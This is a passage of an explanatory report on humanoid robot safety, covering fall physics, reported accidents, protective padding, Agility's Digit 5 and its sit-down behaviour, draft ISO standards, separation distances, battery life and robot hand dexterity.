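Just before the rod hits the floor, all this energy is in its rotation. A rod turning about one end has a moment of inertia of mL²/3, so at angular speed ω

½ × (mL²/3) × ω² = mgL/2

This gives ω = √(3g/L). The top moves at ω × L, so its speed is

v = √(3gL)

The mass cancels out, so a light robot's head hits the floor as fast as the head of a heavy robot of the same height. The table uses the G1's weight, given earlier, and Prather and Keller's average size for current humanoids.

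| Robot | Mass | Height | Energy of the fall | Speed of the top at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 35 kg | 1.3 m | about 220 J | 6.2 m/s |
| Average humanoid | 66 kg | 1.63 m | about 530 J | 6.9 m/s |
| Digit 5 | 129 kg | 1.81 m | about 1,150 J | 7.3 m/s |

All three speeds are more than three times 2 m/s, the highest speed covered by the German group's reassuring finding about heads that are free to move. Extending the results for the heaviest arm to 7.3 m/s gives a Head Injury Criterion of roughly 1,350, which corresponds to a more than 20% chance of serious injury.

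Few people would meet the robot's head at floor level, though. When the top of the rod has come down to a height h, it is moving at

v = √(3g(L − h))

If Digit 5 falls towards an adult whose head is 1.7 m above the floor, the top of the robot drops only 11 cm before reaching that height, where it is moving at about 1.8 m/s. It would reach the head of a child, 1.1 m above the floor, at about 4.6 m/s, compared with about 2.4 m/s for the top of a falling G1. Digit 5 would hit somebody lying on the floor at around 7 m/s, and they would have no room to recoil.

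So small children and anyone already on the ground are in the most danger. A standing adult is hit less hard at first but may not escape the rest of the fall. By the effective-mass formula given earlier, a third of the rod's mass acts at its tip, or 43 kg for Digit 5. That is enough for the robot to knock a person over and land on top of them.

The rod model leaves out several factors. A robot whose knees fold falls more slowly than a rigid rod. A walking robot has extra energy, about 145 J for Digit 5 at 1.5 m/s, and the motors may add more, as Brooks describes. A heavy head or a load held high raises the centre of gravity. The floor may take most of the impact if an elbow or knee lands first, while a hard corner can make a modest blow worse. The model's figures can therefore be too high or too low, so they are better for comparing robots than for predicting an injury.

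In the model, the top of Digit 5 would land 1.8 m from its feet, so the 3-metre advice leaves 1.2 m for a stumble or an outstretched arm. That seems reasonable, though a robot that runs or flips before it falls could use it up. The space needed grows only in proportion to the robot's height, so a small humanoid needs nearly as much room as a large one, even though its fall is much less dangerous.

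### Accidents so far

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of nobody the machines had killed or seriously hurt, according to Humanoid Guide. That depends on whether losing four teeth, as the girl in Xiangyang did, counts as a serious injury. The companies also had a reason to give a favourable answer, and most of the larger robots were working behind barriers or performing under supervision at the time.

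*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) sorts 126 events into twelve kinds of accident. A robot falling onto a person is the most common, with 18 events, or 14%. Next come blows from an arm or the torso (15), movements based on a mistaken perception (13), crushing or pinching while handing something over (12), dropped objects (11) and contact with a swinging leg (10). The other six kinds include harm from tools, startled people, power faults and mishaps while stopping or restarting.

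Wen's data can't establish that a seventh of humanoid accidents are falls onto people. The events came from 48 research papers, 15 demonstration reports and 63 online videos. Those numbers add up to 126, which suggests one event per source. An event needed a visible departure from normal operation and a hazardous outcome, but not an injury. People are more likely to post a video of a dramatic fall than of a pinched finger. The categories also mix causes with outcomes, so a robot that loses power and lands on someone could count as a power fault or as a fall. None of the five robots Wen names is from Unitree, whose machines feature in many of the mishaps reported in the press.

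Wen's findings about timing are more useful. In about 73% of the accidents, two or more warning signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Before a fall, for example, a foot might slip slightly, the torso might jerk as the robot tried to recover, and its centre of mass might then drift sideways. Wen turns such signs into an estimated probability of an accident:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

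m is the number of different kinds of warning sign in a short period, and q is how often signs occur during that period. The constants a, b and c set how quickly the estimate rises. With the invented values a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, one sign gives a probability of 8%, two different signs give 43% and three give 84%. The robot would move more cautiously as P rose.

Wen collected only sequences that ended in a hazard, so nobody can tell from the data how often three warning signs lead to a fall. A humanoid's foot may slip a little many times a day without consequence, and the data would need to include those harmless slips too. Wen demonstrated the method on a simulated fall and has not shown that it prevents real ones.

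One reported injury shows that a humanoid can still be dangerous after it falls. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a G1 that lost its balance in front of a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to grab it. The robot hit the ground, thrashed its limbs and struck him in the nose, which bled. Eren Chen, who says he works for the rival firm Booster Robotics, blamed the robot's training. He said Unitree had trained it to do whatever it takes to stand up again, even if somebody is in the way.

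Chen works for a competitor and may not know how Unitree trained the robot, but Futurism notes that other videos show that fallen G1s often thrash, though not always. If Chen is right, the motors supplied the energy of the blow, and a light body would not have prevented it. Cutting the power would then have helped, because the robot had no further to fall, though the same emergency stop can be the wrong response a second earlier, while a humanoid is still upright.

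A robot can get better at acrobatics and still fall. Unitree's H2-X fell on stage the day after the company released a video of it flipping off a platform about 4 metres high. According to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026), Unitree intends the H2-X for security and emergency rescue. Rescue work could put it next to injured people lying on the ground, where a falling robot does the most harm.

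### Soft protectors

Padding can make a fall less harmful. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that stays soft during slow movement and stiffens within a fraction of a millisecond on impact. Some protective sports clothing uses the same kind of material. In a standard test, they dropped a 5 kg weight from 1 m onto a 12 mm layer. The layer reduced the peak force from 86.8 kN to 11.2 kN.

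Most of the experiments measured how well the robot survived. Without the protectors, it was severely damaged after one or two hard falls, but with them it kept working after more than thirty. It also withstood a tumble down a long staircase and a drop from a second-storey platform. The protectors will save owners a lot of money in repairs, but these results don't directly show that anyone nearby would be safer.

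Two experiments come closer to answering that question. When the team pushed the robot over, padding cut the highest pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. When the robot's arm hit a punching bag, padding cut the highest pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. Lower pressure should mean fewer cuts and perhaps fewer broken bones. But Wang and colleagues used no crash-test dummy and calculated no injury index, and a punching bag can swing away, unlike a person on the floor. The 5 kg weight in the material test also carried only about 49 J, less than a twentieth of the energy calculated for Digit 5 with the rod model.

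The team also trained the robot to control how it falls. They recorded people falling safely, then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in simulation to copy and refine the movements. The robot learned to turn so that padded areas such as its knees landed first, and the training rewarded it for protecting its own joints. A robot that falls among people would also need to learn to fall away from them, even if that means landing on an unprotected camera.

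Padding does not reduce the force of a robot's weight. Digit 5 resting its full weight on someone would press with about 1,270 N, and a G1 with about 340 N. Both exceed the 280 N that the contact rules allow for even a brief push on the chest. In practice the floor would carry part of the load, but a toddler under a large humanoid would still need somebody to lift the robot off.

### A robot that sits down

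Agility aims to keep people out of reach of a fall without using a fence. It unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a humanoid that can work near people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). When its cameras or similar sensors detect someone at a distance, Digit 5 moves around them or stands still to let them pass. If the person comes very close, it can fold its legs and sit down, as TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* explains. It uses lights or sounds to signal what it is about to do. A separate safety controller triggers these responses, so they do not depend on the software that plans the robot's work.

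Sitting down is a sensible response to the emergency-stop problem because a seated robot does little harm when it loses power. A Digit 5 that has lowered its centre of gravity from 90 to 45 cm has half as far to fall and is less likely to topple. Its motors and joints absorb the other half of the potential energy as it sits down.

The approach is a version of speed and separation monitoring, which means slowing or stopping a robot before a person comes within reach. For a humanoid, "within reach" has to include the area it could fall on. Safety engineers often assume that people approach at 1.6 m/s. If the robot took 2 seconds to detect someone and sit down, a figure invented for this example, the person would cover 3.2 m in that time. Because Digit 5 could fall across another 1.8 m, it would have to start reacting while the person was still 5 m away. In a busy aisle, it might spend much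 of the day sitting. Sitting down faster would shorten that distance, but a robot that drops quickly can lose its balance or trap somebody's foot.

The system also has to detect people reliably. According to TecnoAndroid, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, would not say exactly which sensors it uses, and described the computing hardware as part of a safety case that the company is still building. Someone who steps out from behind a shelf may be within 1.8 m before any sensor could have detected them. Sitting down also cannot protect a person who is already close when the robot slips or a leg motor fails.

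Agility calls the goal "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot shares a space with people at a safe distance. This is a weaker kind of safety than that of small robot arms that may touch people under force limits. It does not cover a person leaning on the robot for support, or the robot helping someone out of bed. Brooks thinks humanoids must be safe for uses like these if they are to care for old people at home.

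Experience with earlier models offers limited evidence. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal, but the earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. Even if no Digit had ever fallen in that time, the record would show with 95% confidence only that they fall less often than about once in 22,000 hours. An Agility executive gives 150 robots in a warehouse as an example of what customers may want. If those robots worked 20 hours a day, that rate would still allow about one fall a week.

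The launch dates partly test a forecast in the comments under Brooks's essay. A commenter who seems to work for Agility wrote that the company's "24 month roadmap" to a "collaboratively safe" robot outside the work cell was conservative. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative until they are not, and told the commenter not to hold their breath. Counting from the essay's publication in autumn 2025, the 24 months end in autumn 2027.

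Agility now expects to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of that year, according to techAU. The forecast would come true with months to spare if early access counts, but slightly late if it requires general availability. The new schedule is later than the one chief executive Peggy Johnson had given, which aimed for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. Whether Digit 5 counts as "collaboratively safe" depends on whether that phrase includes contact. Brooks predicted that humanoids would not get certified for areas with people in them until someone built a much safer walking robot. If Digit 5 obtains that certification, he will have been wrong about how long it would take, though perhaps not about the need for a safer robot.

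### Rules for robots that can fall

Digit 5 will probably go on sale before an international safety standard exists for robots of its kind. Prather and Keller found that existing robot standards are mostly written for robots whose base is fixed or stays upright without balancing. The American standard for industrial mobile robots does not exclude legs, but it covers only the danger that a heavy or far-reaching load will tip the robot over. The international standard for personal care robots calls for designers to minimise instability and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs, which don't have to balance.

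The study group concluded that designers of a self-balancing robot cannot eliminate the hazard of a fall, and can only reduce the risk and judge whether what remains is acceptable. It also concluded that stopping a humanoid can create new hazards, which safety standards commonly forbid, because the robot may have to swing an arm or take a quick step to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone. There is also no agreed test of how well a balance system protects people, so each manufacturer has to devise its own proof, and customers have no common way to compare the results.

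An ISO committee is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That points to completion in about July 2028, some months after the planned general release of Digit 5. In mid-2026 ISO listed the text as a committee draft on which consultation had begun. According to TecnoAndroid, the draft was still in committee review in September, and ISO's member countries would vote on it afterward.

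A company can still sell a robot when there is no standard. Agility expects Digit 5 to carry the CE mark, which is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European law. But without a standard, Agility has to make its own case that the robot's behaviour in a fall is safe enough. Agility is also helping to write ISO 25785-1. Companies normally take part in standards work, and they bring knowledge of the machines, but this also gives them a say in the tests their own products must pass.

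The finished standard will leave out many of the situations in which humanoids have already hurt people. According to ISO, it covers workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access, and it does not apply to robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person. For both reasons, it would not have covered the remote-controlled museum robot in Xiangyang. It also would not cover a humanoid in a family's home, which would come under the personal care standard and its wheelchair tests.

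### Wheels, softer bodies and controlled descent

A wide base with three or more wheels comes closest to removing the hazard, because the robot can stand with its power off and the ordinary emergency stop works again. Brooks expects humanoids to get wheels for feet before long, but to start with two. A two-wheeled robot still has to balance, and the draft ISO standard puts it in the same category as a walking robot.

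Even a wide base does not make falling impossible. A wheeled robot tips forward when it brakes harder than

a = g × b/h

where b is the distance from its centre of gravity to the front edge of its base and h is the height of that centre. With b at 25 cm and h at 90 cm, the limit is about 2.7 m/s², so a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs at least 41 cm to stop. If heavy batteries in the base bring the centre of gravity down to 50 cm, it can stop safely in 23 cm. These are simple calculations that a designer can build into the brakes, whereas no comparable formula covers every way in which a walking robot might lose its footing. The price is that the robot gives up stairs.

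Makers who want to keep legs can reduce the harm by building lighter robots. In the rod model, a 30 kg robot as tall as Digit 5 would fall with about 270 J instead of 1,150 J. Its head would come down just as fast, so the robot would still need padding, but it would be much easier to push off someone. Springy legs might also reduce the energy that Brooks worries about. Older Digits had fibreglass springs, and the commenter on his essay says that motors and software can now imitate them. However, imitation springs may stop working when the power fails.

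A controlled descent would deal with many of the remaining falls, but there is little time for one. In the rod model, a robot as tall as Digit 5 takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor from a lean of 5 degrees. That is enough time for a computer to react and for strong motors to bend the knees, if the robot still has power, its legs still work and the floor beneath it is clear. A humanoid lifting an old man out of bed might not have clear floor beneath it, and it would have to keep hold of him on the way down.

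## Mobility, reach and battery life

Mobility is the set of places a robot can get to without anyone carrying it, opening a door for it or laying down a ramp. A wide wheeled base keeps a robot upright, but a single step can keep it out of a room. Mobility differs from autonomy, which concerns who decides where the robot goes. The museum robot in Xiangyang could get to the same places under remote control as it could have under its own software. Mobility also differs from speed, since a slow humanoid can climb stairs that may stop a fast delivery robot on wheels.

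Reach is the space a robot's hands or tools can get to from where it stands. A robot with poor mobility can still have a long reach, as many factory arms do.

### Stairs, doors and high shelves

The humanoid's reach and running time in this table are techAU's figures for Digit 5. The other entries describe typical commercial machines, and individual products differ.

| Robot | Stairs | Closed doors | Rough ground | Reach | Running time |
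|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | No | No | No | A metre or more around its base | No limit on mains power |
| Wheeled base | No | Only automatic ones, unless it has an arm | Poor | Near the floor, unless it has an arm | Usually several hours |
| Four-legged robot | Usually | Only with an arm | Good | Low, unless it has an arm | Often one to a few hours |
| Humanoid | Often | If its hands can work the handle | Fair | Up to 2.2 m above the floor | 90 minutes |
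| Drone | Flies over them | No | Flies over it | Any height, but usually without hands | Usually under an hour |

Drones can get to the most places outdoors, but a closed window stops them, and most unarmed ones carry little more than a camera. The humanoid is the only machine in the table built to use stairs, doors and shelves the way a person does.

Doors may be the hardest of the three. Digit 5 fits through standard doorways, according to Infobae's *Así es el robot que se carga en 9 minutos* (2026). But to open a closed door, a robot has to turn the handle, pull, and step back out of the way without losing its balance, often against a spring that pushes the door shut. A closed door with an ordinary handle can therefore confine a robot that has no trouble with stairs, though it will confine fewer robots as their hands improve.

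A longer reach can create a new hazard even if nothing else about the robot changes. Digit 4 could reach 1.68 m above the floor, just below the top of a 1.7 m adult's head, so it could drop a bin on somebody's foot but could not lift one above that adult's head. Its successor, Digit 5, can reach 2.2 m and repeatedly lift loads of 22.7 kg. A load dropped from that height would fall half a metre before hitting the same adult's head at about 3.1 m/s.

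### Why a fence works

A factory arm is bolted in place, so the fence around it only has to keep people out. The same arm on a wheeled base would hit no harder, but it could go wherever people were. Mobility therefore affects people's exposure to the robot much more than the severity of a blow.

Stairs are a partial exception. A robot of Digit 5's weight would release about 3,800 J falling down a 3-metre flight, more than three times what it releases when it topples on level ground. That energy would be spread over many impacts, but somebody further down the stairs would have little room to step aside.

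A company can still put a fence around a walking robot. Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts factory, according to Humanoid Guide's summary of a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Such a cage has to keep the robot in as well as people out. If a humanoid opened the gate itself, the interlock would stop it just as if a person had opened the gate, though the stop might make the robot fall over. But a customer who keeps the robot in a cage loses much of the benefit of its ability to walk.

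### Keeping a safe distance

Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with a distance that moves with the robot. Hoffmann (2024), in *Humanoid robots*, a set of lecture slides from the Czech Technical University in Prague, breaks the distance down into the person's movement, the robot's movement while it reacts, and its movement while it stops. With an allowance for sensor error, the smallest safe distance is

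S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + E

- v_h × (T_r + T_s) is how far the person walks, at speed v_h, before the robot is still.
- v_r × T_r is how far the robot travels at its original speed v_r during its reaction time T_r. This is the time it takes to detect the person, process the signal and trigger the stop.
- S_s is how far the robot travels while stopping, which takes a further time T_s.
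- E allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving towards them at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and needs another 0.8 seconds to stop. In that one second the person covers 1.6 m. The robot covers 0.2 m while it reacts and, if it brakes evenly, half of 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 m while it stops. With an invented 0.1 m for sensor error,

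S = 1.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.3 m.

Most of this distance comes from the person's own walking. Slowing the robot still makes the distance much shorter, because the robot stops sooner and the person has less time to approach. At 0.5 m/s, with the same braking, the robot stops in 0.4 seconds and the safe distance falls to about 1.3 m. If a child runs at the robot at 3 m/s while it is moving at its original, faster speed, the distance rises to 3.7 m.

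The formula assumes that a stopped robot stays where it is, but a humanoid may topple. Adding Digit 5's height of 1.81 m to the result gives a distance of 4.1 m, though this is an illustration and not part of the published formula. If the robot fell with its arms stretched above its head, its hands would land 2.2 m from its feet, and the distance would be 4.5 m.

Increasing the safe distance from 2.3 m to 4.1 m expands the circle around the robot from about 17 square metres to about 53. If people are spread evenly over the floor, the robot has to stop for roughly three times as many of them. Even if sitting down completely removed the danger of a fall, it would shorten the safe distance only if it took less than about 1.1 seconds longer than an ordinary stop.

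The result also depends on which part of the robot the distance is measured from. In one experiment that Hoffmann describes, the calculation gave 1.17 m, but the system tracked only the base of the arm, not its moving links. The engineers therefore had to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 m, for a total of 1.97 m. On a humanoid, a system that tracks only the torso could miss a hand or foot that is already much closer to the person.

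The stopping time also varies with the robot's posture, speed, planned movement, end effector and load, so a time measured with empty hands may be too short for a robot carrying a heavy bin.

Hoffmann points out that when a robot stops before contact, it hardly matters whether its body is designed to be safe to touch. A heavy industrial arm could be suitable if its braking is reliable. But if the monitoring fails, the arm is still heavy and strong. He warns that a detection system that works 99.9% of the time is not good enough. If people approached a robot 500 times a day, the system would miss one person every two days on average. Most of the people it missed would probably step aside or pass without being hit, but a busy site with many robots would have a lot of near misses.

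### Two small robots in crowds

The two best-known humanoid mishaps of 2026 involved small robots that were too close to people. The first happened on 1 June, Children's Day in China, at an amusement park in the botanical garden in Urumqi, Xinjiang, where a robot, apparently a Unitree G1, was giving a martial arts show. Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) describes it punching and kicking on a carpet while moving steadily forward, with children and parents gathered round. It then turned and kicked a boy of about six, who could not get out of the way.

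The footage shows no cordon and nobody keeping order, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026). The boy's parent complained that staff did not react. The park later posted a video of the robot wearing a note of apology, and advertised that the martial arts shows would go on all day.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, nobody has established why the robot kicked when it did. It may have been following a fixed routine, or its operator may have misjudged the distance. In either case, a gap of a few metres would probably have prevented the injury. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that some commentators called for buffer zones at robot shows. In the same broadcast, a Hong Kong lawmaker asked whether developers should have to keep records of their algorithms' decisions. Such records could help investigators,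 but they would not have kept the boy out of the robot's reach.

The second incident took place at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, a few weeks before Ngo (2026) reported it on 18 March in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*. A humanoid dancing next to a table knocked plates and chopsticks off it. One employee could not pull the robot away, and two more had to help, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*. The robot kept marching on the spot while they held it, until staff switched it off.

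ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026), citing the Mercury News, reports that employees said the robot looked out of control because someone had accidentally selected a more energetic dance. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot had not malfunctioned and that its movements were preprogrammed. The American Bazaar, which identifies the robot as an apparent AgiBot X2, reports that staff had moved it closer to the table than usual at a guest's request. If these accounts are right, the robot performed the dance as programmed but without enough room.

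The table also made the incident more dangerous than the robot's size suggests. Diners at a hot pot restaurant cook their food in simmering broth at the table. An arm that can knock over plates might also tip a pot, and scalds from the broth could be far worse than any bruise from the arm.

Spectators can be kept out of a robot's reach without shrinking the audience. Suppose each one takes up half a metre of a ring around the robot. At 1 m from the robot, the ring holds about 12 people, and a kick with a short step could hit any of them. At 3 m it holds about 37, all out of reach. But a mobile robot that drifts towards the audience at 1 m/s crosses the extra 2 m in two seconds, so besides a cordon it needs a boundary that its software will not let it cross, or an attendant who can stop it quickly.

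Size would matter more if large humanoids performed in the same kind of show, but these two incidents suggest that a robot's light body protects people less well than keeping them at a distance.

### How long a robot can keep going

Most humanoids have to recharge or change batteries after an hour or two, but that can be long enough to travel several kilometres. In 2021 Cassie, a two-legged robot without arms, ran 5 km on one charge in just over 53 minutes, including about 6.5 minutes of troubleshooting, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cassie the bipedal robot runs a 5k* (2021). A robot walking at 1.5 m/s with 90 minutes of power could cover about 8 km, far enough to leave almost any building and travel well beyond it, if the ground was easy and the battery lasted as long as advertised.

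Limited battery life does little to make any single accident less severe, because a kick or a fall lasts only a second or two. It mainly limits how many hours a day people spend near a working robot, and faster charging is weakening that limit. Digit 5 should run for 90 minutes and recharge in nine. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5, il robot umanoide lavora 90 minuti con 9 di ricarica* calculates that this would allow just under 22 hours of work a day, and Agility promises more than 20.

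Digit 5 runs for ten minutes per minute of charging, compared with two for Digit 4, but this raises each robot's possible exposure by only a little over a third. Digit 4 spent about a third of the day at the charger, according to iXBT Live's *Agility Robotics оснащает своего робота новыми аккумуляторами*, so it could work 16 hours a day, compared with 22 for Digit 5. Removing the barrier increases exposure much more, because in normal operation a barrier keeps exposure close to zero however long the robot works.

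Running time on one charge has not steadily improved. The Robot Report wrote in 2025 that an upgraded Digit could run for up to four hours. Agility's new battery runs for less time but charges much faster. This suits a warehouse, where a charging dock is always nearby, but would be less useful for a robot searching a collapsed building.

The 20-hour day is also still a target, according to Ticong (2026) in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, and TecnoAndroid notes that the company presents its figures as goals, not measurements. Neither Agility nor its battery supplier, Nyobolt, has published the battery's capacity or how many charges it can take. At 99 minutes a cycle, a robot working around the clock would charge more than 14 times a day, or about 5,300 times a year. At that rate, a battery that lasted 2,000 full charges would wear out in under five months.

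Charging this fast needs a powerful dock. To replace in nine minutes the energy the robot uses in 90, the dock has to supply ten times the robot's average power, before losses. New Equipment Digest's *Digit* lists a 1,000 watt-hour battery for an early version of the robot, which lasted 1.5 hours in heavy use, an average of about 670 watts. If the much heavier Digit 5 used 1,000 watts, its dock would have to deliver 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. A warehouse could install plenty of these. Other makers avoid the wait by swapping batteries. iXBT Live reports that the Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech, changes its own battery.

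The battery limit will probably disappear first in buildings whose owners install docks or battery stations. These are also the buildings where people will work beside the robots. The limit should last longer outdoors. A homeowner could install a dock too, but a robot that does a few chores a day has little need to work for 20 hours.

Some of the gains in reach and working hours have made robots heavier. The early Digit was 1.58 m tall and weighed 45 kg. Scaled up proportionally to Digit 5's height, it would weigh about 68 kg, but Digit 5 weighs 129 kg. According to TecnoAndroid, Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst explained that the company designed Digit 5 to lift 23 kg containers onto high shelves, shift after shift. He admitted that it is heavy and bulky, and further than he had expected from the robot he imagined when he founded the company. Under the rod model used earlier for falls,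 Digit 5 would topple with more than three times the energy of the early Digit.

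## What robot hands can and cannot do

A humanoid robot that can climb stairs and reach a high shelf still needs dexterity to pick up what it finds there. Some kinds of harm also require dexterity, so clumsy hands limit the harm a robot can do. This limit comes from present engineering, and how long it lasts depends on how fast robot hands improve.

A hand can be strong, precise or full of joints without being dexterous. In 2008 the roboticist Benjie Holson worked on a robot with two different hands, one of them a big two-fingered gripper. The other had 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, as many as a hand on Tesla's humanoid Optimus. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), Holson recalls that the second hand was extremely hard to control, and that he ended up using the gripper for most remote-controlled tasks.

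Strength and precision don't guarantee dexterity. A hydraulic clamp can crush a steel can but cannot turn a key. A factory arm can return to the same point within a fraction of a millimetre all day, but if it grips with a suction cup, it will struggle to pick up a sock because air leaks through the cloth.

In *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the number of joints in a hand and their range of motion describe only what the hand might do, and that engineers should measure dexterity by how well and how fast it performs physical tasks. They also borrow a medical distinction between gross dexterity, in which the fingers and palm together hold an object, and fine dexterity, in which the fingers move an object within the hand, as in writing with a pen.

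Most working robots have simple hands. According to Brooks, the gripper with two parallel fingers dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common type. One German company sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are common in warehouses, where the packaging has changed to suit them. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are tough, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work.

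### What a human hand feels

Holding a glass of water takes the right amount of squeeze. If two fingers press on opposite sides of an object of weight W, each must press with a force of at least

N = W / (2μ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and glass. A half-litre of water weighs about 4.9 N. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with 4.9 N. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each needs about 12 N, which might crush a paper cup. The hand has to stay between the force at which the object slips and the force at which it breaks, and neither is printed on the object.

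Roland Johansson, who has studied touch at Umeå University in Sweden, found that when people pick up an object, they judge its material by sight, predict its weight and choose their force accordingly. When the prediction is wrong, they correct it quickly because they feel so much through their hands.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Merkel cells respond to gentle indentation and help people feel shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Deeper in the skin, Pacinian corpuscles detect vibrations and Ruffini endings detect stretching. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

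A robot hand has to correct a slipping grip quickly. When a glass begins to slide, the hand's skin detects the movement and the fingers tighten until it stops. If the grip supplies only 80% of the friction needed, the glass accelerates downwards at a fifth of the rate of free fall, about 2 m/s². It slides 1 cm if the fingers tighten after a tenth of a second. After half a second, it would have slid 25 cm and left the hand. *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI*, an article on the blog of the computing magazine CACM, estimates that a dexterous robot hand has to interpret its sensor data within 10 to 20 milliseconds and compute each motor correction within 1 to 5 milliseconds.

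An experiment in Johansson's laboratory suggests how much manual skill depends on fingertip touch. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took four times as long. She dropped a match, failed to pick it up from the table and fumbled with the next one. She still had feeling in the rest of her fingers and in her muscles. But she had learned to light matches with working fingertips, and might have done better with years of practice without them.

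### Fingertips compared

Some robot fingertips now outperform human ones on particular measurements. The table uses figures from CACM.

| | Human hand | Research robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial detail | Tells two points apart at about 2.8–3.5 mm | Reconstructs surface shape to 0.03–0.1 mm |
| Small forces | Notices a change of about 16%, or 0.16 N at 1 N | Typical error of 0.026 N, for forces up to about 0.8 N |
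| Pinch force | About 70 N between two fingertips, 70–100 N in a key grip | A few dozen newtons per fingertip |
| Small parts | Places and removes 7 mm pegs in seconds | Many tests use objects at the centimetre scale |

The figures for touch make robots look better than they are, because they compare different things. The human spatial test measures whether someone feels two points as separate, which is harder than responding to fine texture. One of Johansson's papers reports that human receptors are sensitive to detail the size of a single fingerprint ridge, roughly half a millimetre. The human force figure is the smallest change a person notices, while the robot figure is a measurement error under favourable conditions. The robot figures also describe single fingertips, and making a durable skin that covers a whole hand is still an unsolved problem.

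Good touch sensors are becoming cheap. Xinhua's *新型机器人夹爪实现象鼻般的灵敏触觉* (2026) describes a gripper from King's College London, modelled on the tip of an elephant's trunk, that can pick up a grape or a playing card. A camera inside each soft silicone tip films how the silicone deforms, and an AI system uses the images to estimate the object's size and shape and the force on it. The tip costs about $0.66 to make and the whole device less than $100. The device detects forces down to 0.25 N, about five times the weight of a grape, so it would miss the grape's weight but could register a firm squeeze.

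Judging by the pinch figures, present robot hands seem weaker than human hands but strong enough for many jobs. A robot that can press with 30 N at each fingertip has more than enough force to hold the wet glass, but it has difficulty choosing the right force and changing it in time.

### How robots learn to handle objects

Engineers used to program each movement of a robot's hand. Now they mostly train a policy, a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs movements. A major difference between laboratories is where they get their training examples.

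In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance while it records its camera images and joint movements. Holson describes operators repeating an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, then training a neural network to imitate the recordings. Robots have learned to fold towels this way, even though towels can bunch up in endless different ways. But the operator usually cannot feel what the robot touches and has trouble controlling individual fingers, so the recordings leave out much of what a skilled hand does. Judging from videos in 2025, Holson estimated that most such systems were precise to within 1 to 3 cm, and some to less than a centimetre.

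Video of people is much easier to collect. In 2025 the humanoid maker Figure announced that it would train its robots on first-person video of everyday tasks. Tesla reportedly had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts or picked things up. Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Gao and colleagues point out that a developer also needs to translate the recorded movement into commands for a robot with a different body.

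Developers can give a robot hand as much simulated practice as they can pay to compute. Smith reports in *Handle with care*, an article for the computing company Nebius, that in 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube in under four minutes after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. But simulators represent contact imperfectly, and a policy that does well in simulation often does worse on a real hand. When Liconti and colleagues built a simulated copy of their hand tests, they had to use workarounds to imitate gears and screw threads, because the simulator could not reproduce how these work directly.

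More data does not always help. *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, describes research in which robots learned better from consistent demonstrations, generated by a planning program, than from highly varied ones.

The newest policies combine several of these sources. A vision-language-action model starts as a network trained on text and images, so it already has some information about what a teapot is for. Its developers then train it on data from many robot tasks, and finally on demonstrations of the task they want. The American company Physical Intelligence tested how much the middle stage matters in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). A network without that stage completed none of a set of household tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average. The company's own model got 72% of the way.

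These policies still work poorly when conditions change. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, lighting or sock (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*). Each step towards more general skill seems to take about ten times as much data. If a task needs 9 hours of demonstrations on one table, two such steps would raise that to 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. A company could not afford that for every chore, though training on one chore may help with others.

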